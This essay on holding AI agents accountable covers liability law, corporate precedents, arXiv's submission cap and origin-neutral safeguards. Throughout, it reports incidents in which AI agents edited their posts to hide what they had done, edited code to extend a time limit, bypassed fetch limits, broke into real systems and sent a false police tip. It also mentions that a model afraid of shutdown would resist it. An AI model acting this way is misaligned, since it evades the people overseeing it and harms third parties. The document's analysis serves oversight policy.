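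Criminal law relies on people expecting to suffer if they are caught. A thief who goes to prison loses years of her life. An AI agent may not care what happens to it. Even if it does, deleting it leaves other copies of the model running, and its task may end long before any trial. When a member of the project challenged the Mythos 5 agent in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

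Developers could try to give AI something to lose, but Carlsmith's point about human-like motives implies that a model afraid of being switched off would probably resist shutdown.

Punishment also keeps offenders from repeating their crimes, and this can be easier to achieve with AI than with people. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw every copy at once, or retrain the model and change how all of them behave, whereas reforming one person does not reform the others. This advantage disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

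Since a threat may mean nothing to an AI agent, the law can instead threaten the people responsible for it. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that humans create agents and give them tasks, so "people have to take responsibility for that". He was wary of new laws after every incident, but thought that better monitoring and clearer civil liability might address the immediate failures in testing.

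### Companies and states as precedents

An institution can be held to account without being a person, as companies are. A bank cannot go to prison, and it acts through thousands of employees whom its customers never meet. The law instead requires it to register a name and directors and have auditors check its books, and allows courts to take its money. A customer harmed by a mistake can sue the bank without knowing which clerk made it, or whether a clerk or a computer did.

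The same methods can work for AI if a known organisation runs it. AISI kept records of its agents' runs, so its staff could reconstruct what had happened, contact the people affected, and warn GitHub, which hosted the project. The volunteer whom the agent MJ Rathbun attacked had no such help, because the agent's operator was anonymous.

Company law has always been able to rely on people inside the company to report wrongdoing. Suppose a manager needs 30 clerks to falsify invoices, and each clerk has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the fraud has only a 21% chance of staying secret. Now suppose 30 copies of one model do the work instead. Each copy also has a 5% chance of reporting the fraud, but either all of them would report it or none would, so the fraud has a 95% chance of staying secret.

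Developers could compensate by making the model far more likely than a person to report fraud. Auditors could inspect every invoice instead of a sample, since an agent can record everything it does. Both measures involve treating the agents differently from the clerks they replaced, so the company would need to know where it was using AI, which it usually would because it had installed the software.

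Liability is also easier to manage when companies fail at different times. An insurer can pay for one lender's bad loans with premiums from a hundred others. If all of them use the same model to check applications, one flaw can lead to a hundred claims in the same week, more than the insurer's reserves can cover. Registration and audits would identify who owed the money, but the insurer could still be unable to pay the claims.

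States are a less reassuring precedent. They have recognised governments and sign treaties, and some admit inspectors, but nobody can reliably punish a powerful one. Nuclear inspectors look for material that is scarce and hard to make, whereas an AI model can be copied in minutes onto a machine that inspectors don't know about.

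## Oversight that works without knowing who or what acted

Some safeguards work even against an AI that no inspector knows about. A cash machine won't pay out more than an account holds, whether the request comes from the customer, a thief or an AI agent. This limit is an origin-neutral rule, meaning that it applies in the same way whether a human or an AI acted.

The necessity argument starts from the premises that some duties and remedies apply only to AI, and that people can apply them only if they can identify the AI. Origin-neutral rules are consistent with both premises, but the more harm these rules prevent, the less oversight depends on AI-specific duties and remedies.

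### Checking the result

Mathematicians can check some proofs without knowing where they came from. With a proof checker such as Lean, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. The check is the same whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote the proof, and it may take minutes even if the proof took years to find.

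The program guarantees only the statement as written. Lean defines 1/0 as 0 so that users don't have to treat division by zero as a special case. It will therefore accept a proof that some number has a reciprocal of 0, which is false in ordinary mathematics. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

Software tests work similarly. A shop might test that its program charges $40 for a $50 coat at 20% off. Manheim and Homewood note that people can test code from a language model or prove that it meets a specification, but that watching the model write it achieves little. Even a program's own developers often don't understand what a change to it will do.

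Tests usually cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers, a common size in software, has about 18 billion billion possible input pairs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. An attacker can hide a fault among the untested inputs, as the supplier of the lender's loan model could. A formal proof can cover every input, but only for the properties somebody thought to specify.

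Checking is least useful where quality is hard to judge. No program can confirm that a history essay is insightful, and an expert may need hours to find the flaw in a plausible scientific paper. If AI makes such work much easier to produce without making it easier to judge, the people who check it will fall behind.

### Limiting what an account can do

A limit on an account can contain harm even if nobody judges each action. Suppose a company lets each account transfer at most $1,000 a day and reviews all transfers every three days. Anyone who takes over an account can steal at most $3,000 before the review. A thief with 200 accounts could take $600,000, so the limit protects the company only if accounts are hard to obtain.

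Permissions rule out whole kinds of action. An account that can read the payroll but not change it cannot redirect anyone's salary, so the company relies less on noticing a suspicious change in time. Manheim and Homewood give examples of similar limits in machines, such as the set ranges for dose and flow on medical infusion pumps. Such limits can work without human supervision if engineers can specify in advance every situation where they must apply. That is much harder for an agent that browses the web and runs code.

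An agent may also find a way around a limit. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which The AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI, tried to edit the code to extend a time limit when its experiments ran past it, instead of making the experiments faster. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. A limit is therefore more reliable if the agent cannot edit it and it covers every route to the same result.

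### Two papers a month

arXiv, a free online repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review, adopted a strict origin-neutral limit on 1 October 2026. Each submitter may now send in two new papers per calendar month and have at most three active submissions at a time. The limit covers every field and applies whether or not the authors used AI.

In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains on arXiv's behalf that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. With AI tools, that limit is no longer clear. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024. In September 2026 it received 40,363, which led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

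arXiv's moderators are volunteers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time (quoted in Gault, 2026). As a result, other people's papers can wait days or weeks.

arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it, and holds them responsible for everything in their papers. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work, but Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) reported doubts that its staff could enforce this on a large scale. Lindebaum (2026), in *Journals should cap each author's submissions*, argues that journals can't police bans on AI either and should limit volume instead. It is much easier to count an author's papers than to establish how the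 author wrote them.

Submissions to arXiv rose despite the cap, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). At two papers each, 21,076 submitters could reach that total. The blogger telescoper (2026) had predicted that large collaborations would get around the cap by having different co-authors submit, since it applies only to the submitter.

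This does not prove that the cap failed. October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap. A main reason for the policy was to reduce the time moderators spend on the most prolific authors, which the total does not measure.

The cap does burden people who have done nothing wrong. A researcher with three good papers in October has to hold one back or ask a co-author to submit it, while someone with two worthless papers can submit both. Avasthi (2026) points out that rejected papers count towards the limit too. Avasthi also objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have, even though AI tools and lab automation let some researchers get real results in days instead of months.

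arXiv could allow more papers from people whose earlier work passed moderation, but this would favour established researchers. It also has to stop people from opening extra accounts. Since January, new authors have needed an endorsement from an existing one, according to Gault, whereas an academic email address used to be enough.

### Making the principal liable

The law can also make principals pay for harm regardless of the tool they used. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger claimed that the airline's chatbot had misled him about refunds for bereavement fares. Air Canada denied liability for the chatbot's answers. A British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him, reasoning that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

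California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, rules out a similar defence in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI cannot argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 applies only to cases involving AI, so it is not itself origin-neutral. But it prevents people from escaping liability by using AI in place of a person. The victim also does not have to detect the AI from its behaviour, because a defendant who wanted to blame an autonomous system would have to reveal that one was involved.

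Under the statute, the victim still has to prove a case, and defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that they could not have foreseen it, or blame someone else for part of it. The foreseeability defense may be especially useful to a principal whose agent did something nobody asked for.

AB 316 also leaves companies with different liability for software than for staff. An employer usually has to pay for harm that a clerk carelessly causes at work, even if the employer chose and trained the clerk well. Software is not an employee, so the victim may have to show that the company was careless or the product was defective. A company could therefore face less liability after replacing a clerk with an AI that makes the same mistakes.

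Liability gives principals a reason to take precautions that outsiders could not choose for them. Suppose an agent causes $10,000 of damage in one of every 1,000 tasks, an average of $10 per task, and a $2 check on each task would prevent half the damage. A company that has to pay for the damage saves $3 per task by using the check. If the victims bear the loss, the company saves $2 per task by skipping the check.

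This incentive disappears if nobody can find the principal, as with the agent that attacked the Matplotlib volunteer, or if the principal cannot afford to pay. Liability can also fall on the wrong person. Passi and Singh warn that people who supervise agents may become "liability sponges" who take the blame for failures others caused. An employee who has to approve hundreds of an agent's actions a day, without the time or information to judge them, can do little to prevent mistakes. Passi and Singh want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the responsibility.

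### Asking for evidence of the process

A correct-looking result can come from a bad method. Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that tested agents on ordinary tasks, such as running an analysis or producing a plot. Some agents appeared to complete a task, but a closer review found they had taken a shortcut, misaligned the data or relied on a flawed reference. Passi and Singh argue that scientists have to examine an agent's steps as well as its output, because the validity of a scientific claim depends on the method behind it.

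Institutions can ask people for the same evidence. A journal can require the raw data and code behind a paper, and an examiner can ask a student to defend an essay aloud. A student who understands the essay will do well in the oral exam even if AI helped write it, so the exam works without knowing who or what wrote the essay. Collecting drafts to find out whether AI wrote it, however, is an attempt to tell AI apart from humans.

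An institution that can't examine the process itself may rely on someone else's examination. According to The Decoder, arXiv lacks the resources for thorough quality checks, so it relies on peer review elsewhere for review articles and position papers in computer science.

Evidence of how work was done is weak if someone could have produced it afterwards. A model that can write an essay can also write earlier drafts with plausible mistakes. Records kept independently during the work, such as a laboratory instrument's automatic log, are more convincing.

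Examining this evidence also takes time. Fifteen-minute oral exams for 200 students take 50 hours, and an agent can produce longer logs than anyone will read. Passi and Singh add that people may become complacent about an agent that is usually right, which can make its rare failures harder to notice.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model filled in the form as if it might have information about the case.

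The site's records show the tip was marked as spam, and it never reached the police. They first heard about it 81 days after the model sent it, when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

The spam filter kept a false lead from reaching detectives without anyone needing to know that an AI wrote it, and it would have worked just as well against a human prankster. But a spam label does not prove that a tip is false, and a filter can catch a message from a real witness. If an officer had found this tip among the spam, the police might have had to investigate it. They were able to dismiss it because of Anthropic's explanation.

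| Response to the tip | What someone has to know | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it from detectives | What the message looks like | The website |
| Block more messages from the same source | The account or connection it came from | The website |
| Rule it out as evidence | That a model invented it | The police, once informed |
| Hold someone responsible | Who ran the model | The police or a court |
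| Find similar failures | Which model it was, and what it did elsewhere | Anthropic |
| Change the model's training | Which model it was, and how it failed | Anthropic |

The case also shows a weakness in rules that depend on intent. Laws against false reports typically punish people who knowingly lie to the police, as a prankster does. Anthropic's staff had only told the model to invent tasks, and nothing suggests that anyone there meant to send a false tip. If no person knew the tip was false, such a law may not apply to anyone, even though the police received the same message a prankster might have sent. An agent identifier could have linked the tip to Anthropic from the start, but the law would still require that someone knew it was false.

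### Remedies for a particular model

Anthropic responded in ways that the police could not. Fortune reports that the company is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

The company could also compare this failure with others. Its report describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or reached data without the required token or fee. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Each affected organisation saw at most its own incident, so none could have found this pattern alone.

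Developers can also learn from one another's failures. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

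Anthropic later tested two newer models in a simulation of one of these incidents and reported that they took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at "concerning rates". The company could run this comparison only because it knew which model had failed and in what circumstances.

A developer does not always need to identify the model involved before responding. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Stopping everything is fast but also interrupts harmless work. After its incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model involved and also held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the U.S. Congress.

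Rules that treat humans and AIs alike also cannot satisfy someone who wants to deal with a human. Suppose a widower calls a helpline because he wants to talk to a person. An AI could fully follow a rule that every caller must get kind and accurate answers, and he still wouldn't be talking to a person. If its voice is convincing, he can't tell by listening, but the helpline knows whom it employs. A rule requiring the helpline to disclose when an AI answers could therefore protect him, and an inspector could enforce it by comparing the helpline's calls with its staff records.

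### Where developers' records end

Developers and deployers can identify their own systems from logs, even if the output looks entirely human. A false tip that read exactly like one from a worried neighbour would still have left a transcript at Anthropic. Retraining does require somebody to identify the model, as premise 2 of the necessity argument states, but the developer can do so from logs, without the observable difference in output or behaviour that premise 3 requires.

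A developer can have a record of an event and still overlook it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reports that Anthropic's first search missed a January incident, which the company disclosed in September. By then it had scanned 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Manheim and Homewood point out that auditing logs helps only if the procedure can detect what happened.

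Outsiders also depend on the developer to investigate and to tell them what it finds. Casar's office asked in its letter whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers insist on access to incident records and on an independent review. The Philadelphia police had no such arrangement and did not know that an incident had occurred.

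If someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer, the developer receives no transcript. The person running the model may keep logs, but can also delete them.

When someone copies a paragraph from a chatbot and posts it on a forum, the developer's log records that the model wrote it and which account asked for it, but not that it was posted. A moderator could ask the developer to search its logs for the paragraph, but would first have to guess which developer to ask. The search might also fail if the user had reworded the paragraph or the developer had deleted the conversation to protect privacy.

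Companies may not know about all the AI their employees use. An employee who writes a safety report with a chatbot on her own phone leaves no record in her employer's logs. The chatbot's developer may have the conversation but no reason to connect it with the company. If the report gives the wrong pressure limit for a boiler, an engineer can still find the error by checking the figure against the manufacturer's manual. The company is also responsible for the report, regardless of who or what wrote it.
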